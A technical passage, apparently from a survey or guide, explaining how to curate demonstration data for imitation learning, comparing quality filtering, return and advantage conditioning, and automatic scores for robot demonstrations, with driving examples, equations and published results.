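4. **Sweep the cut-off.** Train policies on everything and on the top 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%, and train others on random subsets of the same sizes. The gap between a top 10% policy and a random 10% policy shows what quality adds, and the gap between the random 10% and the full dataset shows what quantity adds. Repeat each run several times. In Liu and colleagues' Walker2d test, the standard deviation across five runs of plain cloning was as large as the average return.
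5. **Count what is left at each cut-off.** List the number of people, and the number of examples of each situation that the policy must handle. If a necessary situation has almost no examples left, loosen the cut-off for that situation alone.
6. **Compare the policies on something other than the rating.** Include the average result and the worst few percent, since a filter that favors risk-takers can improve the best results while making both of these worse. If several cut-offs perform about equally well, choose the mildest.

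## Telling the policy the outcome instead of discarding demonstrations

Even a mild cut-off can remove useful recordings, such as the few drives in which an ambulance comes up behind the car. A return-conditioned policy avoids this by learning from both good and bad drives. The developer then asks it for a good one.

### Training on returns and requesting one

In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version of this idea under the name *upside-down reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning methods usually predict reward from actions, whereas his method predicts actions from the reward that the developer wants. The steps below use the way of updating the request that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, set out:

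1. At each moment of each demonstration, add up the rewards still to come. This sum is the *return-to-go*, $g$.
2. Train the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and the return-to-go. This is behavior cloning with one more input.
3. To use the policy, choose a return to request, such as 90 points.
4. After each action, subtract the reward just earned from the request. Once the car has earned 30 points, the request becomes 60.

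The best-known version, the Decision Transformer, uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It bases each action on the current situation and the history of situations, actions and returns-to-go.

The developer can keep a trip that earned 20 points because it shows how to earn 20 points, even though the driving was poor. The trip also contains information about lanes, signs and how the car responds to the wheel, which may help the policy when the developer requests a score of 90.

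### The demonstrators' habits under a request

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this training produces with unlimited data and a perfect fit. By Bayes' rule, the policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the demonstrators' own policy, $P(g \mid s,a)$ is how often they earned the return $g$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(g \mid s)$ is how often they earned it from that situation overall. The policy therefore scales the demonstrators' probability of each action by how much more or less likely the requested return is after that action than from the situation overall.

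If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, conditioning on a return of 1 gives the same formula as cloning only the successes. In the support example, a policy trained on all 1,000 replies and asked for a good one would admit uncertainty 11% of the time, the same rate as the clone of the filtered data. Conditioning changes how the policy learns, but a perfectly trained policy still imitates a selected group of demonstrators.

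The policy also inherits the demonstrators' habits. If rolling stops don't affect the return, the policy makes them as often as the demonstrators did, whatever return the developer requests. Requesting a highly rated support reply also produces the formality of long-serving staff, because the formula depends on which actions go with high returns, whether or not they cause them.

If demonstrators strongly favor the worse option, their preference can cancel out a large difference in success rates. Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, but demonstrators choose the better one only 10% of the time. Both options then produce equally many successes on average ($0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$), so a policy conditioned on success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% for the demonstrators and 90% for someone who always takes the better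 option. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tested several versions of this setup in *Dichotomy of Control*, with 1,000 recorded choices. Return conditioning and filtered cloning ended up with no preference between the options in every version.

### Requesting a lucky result

The formula has a worse consequence when results depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates it with three actions that demonstrators take equally often. The first is safe and always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average reward is −2.5. The third is a different gamble that never gives exactly 1.

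Suppose the developer requests a return of 1. Every safe choice in the data earned it, and so did half of the choices of the first gamble, so the safe choices outnumber the gambles two to one among the examples that match the request. The policy takes the safe action two thirds of the time and gambles the remaining third. On average it earns

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17,$$

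although it could have had 1 for certain. More data would not help, because the policy has learned the correct answer to the wrong question. It reproduces what people did when they ended up with 1, and some of those people were lucky.

Drivers gamble in the same way at a late yellow light. In an invented log, 1,000 drivers reach such a light. Of the 300 who run it, 99.5% arrive early and 0.5% crash. The other 700 stop, and 40% of them still arrive early. An early arrival scores 1, a late one 0 and a crash −1,000.

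| | Demonstrators | Policy asked to arrive early |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the light | 30% | 52% |
| Arrives early | 58% | 71% |
| Crashes per 1,000 trips | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Average score | −0.9 | −1.9 |

The policy arrives early more often, as the developer requested, but its average score is twice as bad. No driver who crashed arrived early, so running the light never leads to a crash in the trips that match the request. Filtering on early arrival would produce the same policy.

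### Conditions for getting the requested return

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy earns close to what the developer requests under three conditions.

- **The data cover the return.** From every starting situation, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the demonstrations earned the requested return.
- **The world is nearly deterministic.** Each action in each situation has one usual result, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting situation can be random.
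- **The request is consistent.** It falls by exactly the reward earned at each step, as in the procedure above.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task lasts $H$ steps, then on average the policy falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic world $\epsilon$ is 0, so a policy asked for the best possible return achieves it, provided that some demonstrators did. The guarantee weakens quickly as surprises become more common or fewer demonstrators earn the requested return. For a task of 20 steps, with surprises one time in 1,000 and a return that a tenth of demonstrators earned, the bound allows a shortfall of 4.8 out of a possible 20. If only 1% of demonstrators earned that return, the bound rises to 40.8, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 20.

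Traffic is hard to fit into these conditions because other road users are unpredictable. Outcomes also look random to the policy when they depend on something the driver saw but the log omits, such as the child looking the wrong way.

A small change in the requested return can reverse the policy's choice. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with illustrative numbers, a safe action always returns 0.99, while a risky one returns 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. A policy asked for a return of 1 always takes the risky action, because the safe one never returns 1, but a policy asked for 0.99 always takes the safe action. Filtering is less sensitive here. If demonstrators choose each action half the time and the developer keeps every example with a return of at least 0.9, 99% of the kept examples are safe choices.

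The method can fail even in a deterministic world if the data has low coverage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane, with a reward of 1 for each step in a central goal and a penalty of 1 for each step in a ring around it. The recordings came from a random walk, which usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so almost no trajectory had a positive return. The return-conditioned policies also failed to achieve positive returns. They did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal, because ordinary trajectories then showed which direction was better.

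### Joining parts of different demonstrations

Suppose one driver merges well and then misses an exit, while another merges badly and takes the exit smoothly. A good policy would copy the first driver's merge and the second driver's exit, which researchers call *stitching*. A return-conditioned policy generally can't do this, because each return covers the whole rest of a trip and no driver in the data made the combined trip.

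Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a maze. Half of the recordings reached the goal by a detour, and the other half started along the direct route but stopped partway. The best route joins the start of the direct recordings to the end of the detour recordings. The best recording had a return of 71.8, but the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and a policy cloned from the top 10% of recordings averaged 54.0.

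To create the missing trips, they trained one model to predict how the maze responds to actions and another to imitate the demonstrators, then used the two together to generate new trajectories. They kept only the trajectories whose predicted return was higher than the best recording's and trained a return-conditioned policy on them. That policy averaged 91.5. On three simulated robot tasks, the same method succeeded 48% to 68% of the time, while the Decision Transformer never succeeded.

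The remedy again filters very strictly, this time on predicted returns. Some of the highest predictions may come from errors in the world model, such as a nonexistent gap in a wall. Zhou and colleagues also leave random environments as an open problem, so the method doesn't yet solve the yellow light case.

### How it compares with cloning the top few percent

According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, conditioning and cloning a top percentage of demonstrations have nearly the same guarantees when the goal is a high return. The two methods differ mainly in how much data they learn from. With a cut-off at the top 10% of 5,000 drives, the clone learns from 500 drives and the return-conditioned policy from all 5,000. Conditioning should do better if the other 4,500 contain useful information about how to drive. But the policy also has to learn how people behave at every level of return, which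 is harder and may reduce that advantage.

Their tests on standard simulated tasks fit this account. Return conditioning beat both kinds of cloning on recordings of people manipulating a pen, where the demonstrations were good but not perfect and the reward gave frequent feedback. On most of the other datasets, reinforcement learning beat both return conditioning and cloning. The gap was largest in mazes that required stitching.

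### Replacing each return with an average

One way to deal with luck is to label each demonstration with the average result of behaving in that way. Paster and colleagues do this with a method called ESPER:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help to predict people's actions and penalizes groupings that help to predict what the world does next.
2. Another model estimates the average return in each group.
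3. The policy trains on all the trajectories, with the group's average in place of the actual return.

The training discourages separating the lucky drivers who ran the yellow light from the unlucky ones, because that grouping would help predict whether there was cross traffic. All the drivers who ran the light therefore end up in one group, with an average score of −4.0. The drivers who stopped average 0.4, so a policy asked for a score of 0.4 stops at the light.

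Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three games of chance. The first was the gambling example. The second was Connect Four against an expert that sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the Connect Four data came from a near-optimal player, and half from a player that always played the right column to exploit this mistake. The third was a version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that deliberately gives low estimates to unfamiliar actions.

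| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (but see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's table gives the Decision Transformer a score of 0.8 in Connect Four, but its text puts the limit at 0.2, a win rate of 60%. The lower figure is more plausible because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. In the game 2048, using twenty times as much data did not improve ordinary return conditioning.

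ESPER works only if the data include the failures. The NAVSIM benchmark's builders, for example, removed scenes in which the human driver was at fault in a collision. If the crashes are removed, the remaining drivers who ran the light average a perfect 1, and ESPER would favor running it. Rare failures may also be missing by chance. With a crash rate of 0.5%, 300 runs have a 22% chance of including no crashes, and real crash rates are much lower.

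Yang and colleagues point out two other weaknesses of ESPER. It allows for randomness in what happens next but not in the reward itself, and it can blend two very different behaviors that have the same average return. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, gives the policy a learned description of the behavior to follow. Training prevents this description from carrying information about future rewards or events beyond what the situation and action already reveal. To use the policy, the developer samples many descriptions, estimates the average return of each and picks the one with the highest estimate.

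In a simulated walk across slippery ice, Dichotomy of Control did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the recordings were good. When most of the recorded moves were random, it still learned a reasonable policy, while the Decision Transformer barely improved on plain cloning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching.

### Requests that no demonstrator met

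Developers want to request a higher return than anyone in the data achieved. The formula is undefined in that case, because both probabilities in the fraction are zero. The policy still produces an action, which depends on how the network extrapolates from lower returns.

Even a modest target score may be higher than any demonstration achieved in a particular situation. Suppose that drivers who pull over for an ambulance always lose points for the delay. Their recordings stay in the training data, but none of them pairs an ambulance with a high score. A policy asked for a high score might keep going when an ambulance approaches, as high-scoring drivers do on ordinary roads, so training on demonstrations like these doesn't guarantee that the policy will use them.

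A developer can limit the requested return to one that a fair number of people achieved from a similar situation. The developer can also label some of the best demonstrations with higher returns than they earned, so that the policy learns to imitate the best demonstrators when the requested return is too high.

### Scoring single actions by their advantage

The *advantage* of an action is how much better things go after it than they usually go from the same situation. With $Q(s,a)$ now the average return after taking action $a$, and $V(s)$ the average return from the situation overall,

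$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

A driver who pulls over for an ambulance can have a positive advantage, because the driver is compared with others who had an ambulance behind them. A smooth merge can also have a positive advantage on a trip that later goes wrong. *Advantage filtering* keeps only the actions whose advantage passes a threshold, as in Grigsby and Qi's experiments. *Advantage conditioning* keeps every action, labels each one positive or negative, and gives the policy the positive label at deployment.

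Advantages remove luck only if $Q$ really is an average. A common shortcut estimates the advantage from a single recording, by adding the rewards earned over the next $N$ steps to the value of the situation reached and subtracting the value of the starting situation:

$$A \approx r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t).$$

This removes luck after step $t+N$ but keeps luck before it. At the yellow light, a driver's situation is worth −0.92 on average. A driver who gets across safely reaches a situation worth 1, so the advantage is 1.92. A driver who stops reaches one worth 0.4, so the advantage is 1.32. With a threshold of 0, nearly everyone counts as positive, and the policy runs the light 30% of the time, about as often as the demonstrators. With a threshold of 1.5, only the drivers who ran the light and survived count as positive, so the policy always runs it.

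### Advantage conditioning in robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage conditioning for a policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the training method, called RECAP. It starts with a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The developers then repeat the following steps:

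1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert operator takes control to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. An action counts as positive if its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The policy receives this mark as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
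4. The policy trains on all the data so far, and the developers request positive actions when they run it.

Adding the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and roughly halved failures. In a test with a single T-shirt, the policy often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, in which an attempt counted as a success only if the collar faced up, it succeeded 97% of the time. These gains come from practice as well as conditioning, so they don't show how much conditioning alone would help with a fixed set of human demonstrations.

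Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which gives low-advantage actions little weight and which they describe as effectively filtered imitation. On the same laundry data, advantage-weighted regression produced a policy with a reasonable success rate, but the policy was much slower than RECAP's. But it started from a model that had not been trained with advantage marks, so the difference may not come only from the final stage of training.

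The marks reflect several judgments about whom to imitate. Every step subtracts one point, so an action that takes extra time tends to count as negative unless it makes success more likely. A robot gets no credit for smoothing a sleeve if the people judging success don't check sleeves. Operators' corrections and all demonstrations that introduce a new task count as positive whatever the value estimate, so the policy learns an operator's awkward habits as examples of good work. Amin and colleagues say that always marking corrections as positive is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

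Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared conditioning and filtering more directly in *ALIGN*. They recorded people guiding robots through tasks. Half the demonstrations were ordinary, and half included deliberate mistakes and recoveries. A classifier marked each moment as positive or negative. They tested each policy 50 times on opening a wardrobe door.

| Training on the wardrobe task | Success | Average time when successful |
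|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations only | 28% | 50.2 s |
| All demonstrations, without marks | 34% | 51.7 s |
| Conditioning, with marks like those in RECAP | 64% | 42.5 s |
| Filtering, with ALIGN's marks | 76% | 50.5 s |
| Conditioning, with ALIGN's marks | 86% | 43.2 s |

The filter discarded only 5.7% of the moments, yet it raised success from 34% to 76%. Conditioning on the same marks did 10 points better than filtering, but that is five more successes in 50 attempts and could easily be chance. The filter also beat conditioning on the RECAP-style marks. For this task, accurate marks may have mattered more than the choice between conditioning and filtering, although conditioning produced faster movements.

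ALIGN's classifier learned from image pairs from ordinary demonstrations. It counts a pair as positive if the later image seems to come more than 30 frames, or about a second, further into the task. ALIGN then labels an action positive if the robot has made visible progress over the previous 50 frames. The classifier cannot distinguish pauses from failures. That may be acceptable for a robot handling a wardrobe door, but a car waiting for a pedestrian would also appear to be making no progress.

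The mark can also have little effect on the movements a policy predicts, as Wang and colleagues found when they added it to the written instruction. When they fed it directly into each layer of the part of the network that generates movements, success rose from 70% to 90% at stacking bowls and from 40% to 56.7% at hanging a key, over 30 attempts each. Developers can check for this problem before running the robot by switching the mark from positive to negative and measuring how much the predicted action changes.

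### When to condition and when to filter

Filtering is the better starting point when the rating is a simple pass or fail and plenty of good demonstrations remain. The policy is easier to train, a request for an unrealistic outcome can't disrupt its behavior, and the developer can inspect exactly what it learned from. The wardrobe experiment suggests that removing a few clearly bad moments may be enough.

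Conditioning is worth the extra work when data are scarce or when the lower-rated demonstrations show behavior the policy needs, such as recovering from mistakes. The marks should then apply to single actions or short segments, since the return of a whole trip doesn't show which parts of a bad trip were good. The developer should also train a filtered clone on the same ratings for comparison, because with perfect learning the two may be the same policy.

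A conditioned policy also retains the ability to behave badly. ESPER could win or lose at Connect Four almost perfectly, depending on the return that Paster and colleagues requested. This control is useful in a game, but a driving policy trained on reckless trips could reproduce them if a software error set the requested return too low. If a behavior must never occur, it is safer to remove it from the examples the policy imitates and keep the recordings for estimating how often each action leads to harm.

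Luck in the ratings affects conditioning and filtering equally. If the outcome depends heavily on chance, the developer should average results over many people who took the same action in similar situations, including those who failed, before using either method. In the yellow light example, this averaging leads both methods to favor stopping.

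## Scoring robot demonstrations automatically

Few developers can pay people to grade every moment of thousands of recordings, so robotics researchers have developed scores that a computer can calculate. Robotics also offers the best controlled tests of these scores, because researchers can train a policy on the demonstrations a score selects, run it a few dozen times and count the successes.

### Six operators in robomimic

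Many of these tests use robomimic, a dataset from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It includes demonstrations by six people who operated simulated robot arms by remote control. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 successful demonstrations per task. The tasks include picking up a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can), fitting a square nut over a rod (Square) and passing a hammer between two arms (Transport).

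Mandlekar and colleagues then trained policies on different groups of operators. The table gives success rates on Square for plain behavior cloning and for a version with memory, which also uses the preceding moments.

| Training data | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| All six operators (300 demonstrations) | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Without the inexperienced pair (200) | 56.7% | 74.0% |
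| Experienced pair only (100) | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Inexperienced pair only (100) | 22.0% | 39.3% |

The grades clearly reflect skill, since the experienced pair's data produced much better policies than the inexperienced pair's. But filtering by grade helped plain cloning only slightly and made the policy with memory worse. Perhaps a policy with memory can infer which kind of operator it is imitating, and so learn from the weaker ones without blending everyone's habits. Even accurate scores aren't enough to decide whether to discard the low-scoring demonstrations.

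### How the motion looks

Skilled hand movements tend to be smooth, while tremor and hesitation add rapid wobbles. RINSE, the method that Kulkarni and colleagues propose, measures this in two ways. *Spectral arc length* uses a Fourier transform to split the speed of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, then measures the length of the curve that their strengths trace:

$$\text{SAL} = -\sum_k \sqrt{(f_k-f_{k-1})^2+(L_k-L_{k-1})^2},$$

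where $L_k$ is the logarithm of the strength at frequency $f_k$. Scores closer to zero mean smoother motion. *Trajectory-envelope distance* fits a simple curve to the hand's path and measures how far the recording strays from it. It treats the stretches before and after the gripper touches something separately, so that necessary jolts count less.

The argument for smoothness starts from the error that many robot policies minimize in training, the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. If $\mu(s)$ is the demonstrators' average action in situation $s$, then

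$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s)-a\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s)-\mu(s)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid s)].$$

Removing jittery demonstrations can reduce the last term, which no policy can do, and leaves a clearer signal to learn from. This helps when everyone is attempting the same movement and some people do it unsteadily, but not when the average action is wrong.

| Task | Kept | All data | Spectral arc length | Envelope distance |
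|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, six operators | 50 of 300 | 39% | 55% | 46% |
| Square, six operators | 50 of 300 | 76% | 72% | 75% |
| Tool Hang, one experienced operator | 100 of 200 | 63% | 71% | 58% |
| Push Block, real robot | 100 of 200 | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Pick and Place, real robot | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% |

Training on one-sixth of the data raised the success rate on Transport by 16 percentage points. On Tool Hang, where the robot assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, one measure helped and the other hurt, so a developer has to test both. Each real-robot policy had only 25 trials, so the gain from 68% to 88% on Push Block is five more successes. But random subsets of the same sizes averaged 59% on Push Block and 55% on Pick and Place, so the scores did pick out useful demonstrations.

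*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) reports larger gains with untrained users. Five older adults taught a robot to open a microwave, and dropping the worst-scoring 40% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. On simulated data from 15 untrained users, dropping the worst-scoring half raised success from 31% to 86% on the Can task and from 44% to 79% on the Square task for policies that did not use camera images. On robomimic, the same filter changed success by at most 9 points.

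Their score may not measure smoothness, though. It adds up the power at every frequency of the hand's position, and Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, says that this total is

$$\sum_k |X_k|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t\|^2$$

for a recording with $T$ positions $x_t$. Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave the total unchanged, so the formula as published cannot detect wobbles. It does depend on duration. A recording that takes twice as long over the same path gets a total about four times as high, which counts as worse. Since robomimic's weaker operators took longer, the score may work by favoring quick demonstrations.

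### How much progress a step makes

One demonstration can contain both a fumbled grasp and an excellent placement. SCIZOR, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, introduced, therefore scores individual moments:

1. A network learns to guess how much time passed between two images from the same demonstration.
2. The network then examines every two-second stretch. If the images look only half a second apart, the stretch is 1.5 seconds behind schedule.
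3. SCIZOR spreads this penalty over the moments in the stretch and blends it with the average for the whole demonstration.
4. It deletes moments whose penalty exceeds a threshold, along with near-duplicates of other moments.

| Data | Deleted | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| robomimic (Can and Square) | 29.6% | +5.4 points |
| Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings | 15.8% | +8.1 points |
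| Sirius-Fleet, real-robot runs with human interventions | 7.9% | +32.9 points |

Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying several on robomimic and Open X-Embodiment. Sirius-Fleet is therefore the fairest test, and it shows the largest gain. They also inspected a sample of the moments SCIZOR flagged for poor progress, and most showed slow motion, failed grasps or pauses.

SCIZOR assumes that good work progresses steadily, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of stirring food or waiting for it to cook. An operator who slows down near a fragile glass would also look unproductive, much as a patient driver does under the NAVSIM score.

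### How much a demonstration changes the policy's results

Smoothness and progress are guesses about what makes a demonstration useful. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the usefulness itself, by asking how the policy's results would change if training gave one demonstration slightly more weight. Retraining without each demonstration in turn would answer a similar question, but 300 demonstrations would take 300 training runs. *Influence functions* approximate the answer from a single run:

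1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot. Mark each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. Take an action from one of those runs and an action from a demonstration. Calculate which change to the policy's parameters would make the first action more likely, and which would make the policy imitate the second one better. If the two changes point in similar directions, the demonstration encouraged the policy's action.
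3. Add up these comparisons for each demonstration, counting them positively for successful runs and negatively for failed ones.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

The mathematics is an application of the chain rule. Let $\ell(\xi)$ be the imitation error on demonstration $\xi$, $\epsilon$ the extra weight on it, and $C$ the matrix that describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained parameters. Adding weight moves the parameters in the direction $-C^{-1}\nabla\ell(\xi)$, so the expected return $J$ changes at the rate

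$$\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla J^{\top} C^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\xi), \qquad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The second formula needs only the policy's own runs and their results, so nobody has to model the physics of the task.

A version of CUPID that also penalizes demonstrations with erratic influence beat the published policy for Transport, using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. Without this penalty, CUPID improved success by 38% on a real robot tying a figure-eight knot. Agia and colleagues found that selecting demonstrations by intuitive quality scores sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random.

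One of CUPID's real-robot tasks shows how an intuitive score can mislead. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin, while the rest picked it up and placed it. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy slid the bin every time and always failed. CUPID shifted the data toward picking up, and success rose to between 84% and 88%. Under a score that favored consistent demonstrations, the people who picked up the bin ranked lower because their movements varied more, and the resulting policy kept sliding it.

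This comparison favors CUPID somewhat, because CUPID used runs with the altered bin while the consistency score used only the original recordings. CUPID also depends on the success label. If a run that scratches the shelf still counts as a success, CUPID won't filter out demonstrations for scratching it.

Other groups have had mixed results with influence scores. In tests by Sojib and colleagues, CUPID's selections averaged 53% success, compared with 58% for the unfiltered data, although researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that naive use of influence functions selects redundant examples that cover few situations. Its corrected version outperformed methods based on similarity between situations and actions by up to 30 points on real robots.

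The benefit of filtering also depends on the task. In CUPID's tests, about 15% of the Lift data was enough for the best results, while removing almost any demonstration from Square made the policy worse. Yet RINSE used a sixth of the Square data and nearly matched the results of training on all of it. The two studies trained different networks, so a developer can't assume that a safe cut-off for one policy will be safe for another.

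### An audit with planted defects

These studies mostly test a score on data whose faults nobody has fully listed. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, planted known faults instead. A scripted controller moved a simulated arm to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Bedi then damaged 40% of the demonstrations in one of two ways:

- **Subtle defects:** shaky actions, a rapid tremor, an ending cut off halfway, or a detour that repeats part of the movement in reverse.
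- **Early release:** the gripper opens while carrying the object and drops it before the goal.

Seven scores ranked the demonstrations without using the defect labels. The detection figures below give the probability that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so 0.5 is chance, and a figure below 0.5 means the score tends to rank defective demonstrations higher. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained on the early-release demonstrations kept using each score.

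| Score | What it examines | Detects subtle defects | Detects early release | Success after filtering early releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Unusual action statistics | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Length | Number of steps | 0.63 | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Smoothness | Spectral arc length | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Entropy | Variety of actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Ensemble | Several action statistics combined | 0.00 | 0.29 | 32.0% |
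| Nearest neighbors | Similarity to other demonstrations, including positions | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | Agreement with the typical path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |

Without filtering, the policy succeeded 36.0% of the time, and a perfect filter would have raised this to 62.7%. All five scores that examined only actions missed the early releases, and the smoothness score tended to rank them above clean demonstrations. The recorded actions did include the command to open the gripper, but summaries such as average variation hid it. Trajectory alignment detected most early releases but hardly improved the policy, so detection alone is not enough to judge a score.

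The subtle defects were easier to fix. The policy succeeded 55.3% of the time without filtering, 71.3% with the isolation forest, and 72.0% with a perfect filter. Bedi explains that random shaking tends to cancel out when a policy averages over many demonstrations, whereas an early release teaches the same wrong action at the same point each time.

The success rates are rough, because Bedi trained each policy only three times and some results varied by 20 points. Smoothness, for example, raised success on the subtle defects to 70.0% even though it detected them no better than chance. Bedi also acknowledges choosing the defects so that only one of the two kinds would show up in action statistics.

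### Reconciling the audit with the smoothness results

RINSE assumes someone has already removed the failed demonstrations. Bedi's early releases all fail, so an accurate success check would remove them before smoothness was considered. The audit's warning therefore applies mainly to datasets with unreliable success labels.

The demonstrators also differ. In robomimic, a jerky recording probably comes from an inexperienced operator, who may also choose worse grips and approaches, so smoothness helps to identify a person worth imitating. Bedi's demonstrations all come from one script, so smoothness can't help to tell demonstrators apart. Smoothness may therefore be a rough measure of who made a recording, and it would fail wherever steady hands and good judgment don't go together, as with a person who has a tremor but makes excellent decisions.

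An experiment could test this by taking successful demonstrations from people of varied skill and adding mistakes that don't prevent success, such as knocking over a neighboring cup. If the flawed demonstrations score as high on smoothness as the clean ones, a policy trained on the smoothest demonstrations will knock over cups too. Selecting drivers for smooth driving carries the same risk.

### Why clean successes leave a policy fragile

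Filtering out every mistake can still harm a cloned policy, because it also removes the examples of people recovering from mistakes. Without those examples, the policy's small errors lead to bigger ones, a problem researchers call *compounding error*. Training on too few demonstrations causes the same problem.

Recovering from mistakes matters most in long tasks. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step, and a slip ruins every step that follows, it loses roughly $0.001 \times H^2/2$ steps on average over $H$ steps. That is about 5 steps for a 100-step task and about 19 for a 200-step task. If the policy can recover within 5 steps, it loses only about 0.5 steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

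The problem is worse in some unstable systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid exponentially growing errors if it is trained only on an expert's normal behavior. It proposes adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so the data includes situations just off the usual path.

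Recoveries are rare even before filtering. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the recordings. At that rate, about 11 of 300 demonstrations would include a recovery, and keeping 50 at random would leave about two. Filtering by smoothness and speed will probably leave fewer, because recovering takes extra time and abrupt movements. SCIZOR is designed to delete a fumble and keep the recovery, but its published formula carries part of each penalty forward to later moments, so it may also delete the start of the recovery.

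Standard tests can hide the resulting weakness. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy called OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97% on four sets of ordinary tasks, but 23% when it started from situations in which robot policies had actually gone wrong. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, in which carrying on as before would fail. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four policies recovered from their own errors on physical robots, and found rates from 3% to 31%.

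### Putting recoveries and failures back

Hu and colleagues collected recoveries deliberately. An operator watched the policy and took over when it was about to fail. The operator moved the robot back to a familiar position, then completed the current step, and the recording ended there. The policy learned by ordinary cloning from these interventions, full demonstrations, and its own complete successes.

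With five hours of data, the policy hung a shirt on a hanger 78.3% of the time. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations, though on a different robot. In Hu and colleagues' own comparison on this task, their method needed at most half as much data as collecting more full demonstrations did. It also beat a method whose interventions mostly pushed the task forward without first moving back. Returning to a familiar position is usually easier than finishing a difficult step, and it allows another try. If each try works 60% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of three succeeds about 94% of the time.

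Moving back undoes progress, so these recordings would tend to get lower scores on a progress measure like SCIZOR's. An automatic filter might therefore delete the demonstrations that helped most here.

Adding recoveries helped less in a study by Liu and colleagues, who mixed 3,184 human-recorded recoveries into the training data. OpenVLA-OFT's average success from failure states rose only from 23% to 25%, and another model's from 18% to 21%, while scores on the ordinary tasks hardly changed. Hu and colleagues may have seen a larger gain partly because their recoveries started from their own policy's errors and they collected new recoveries in every round.

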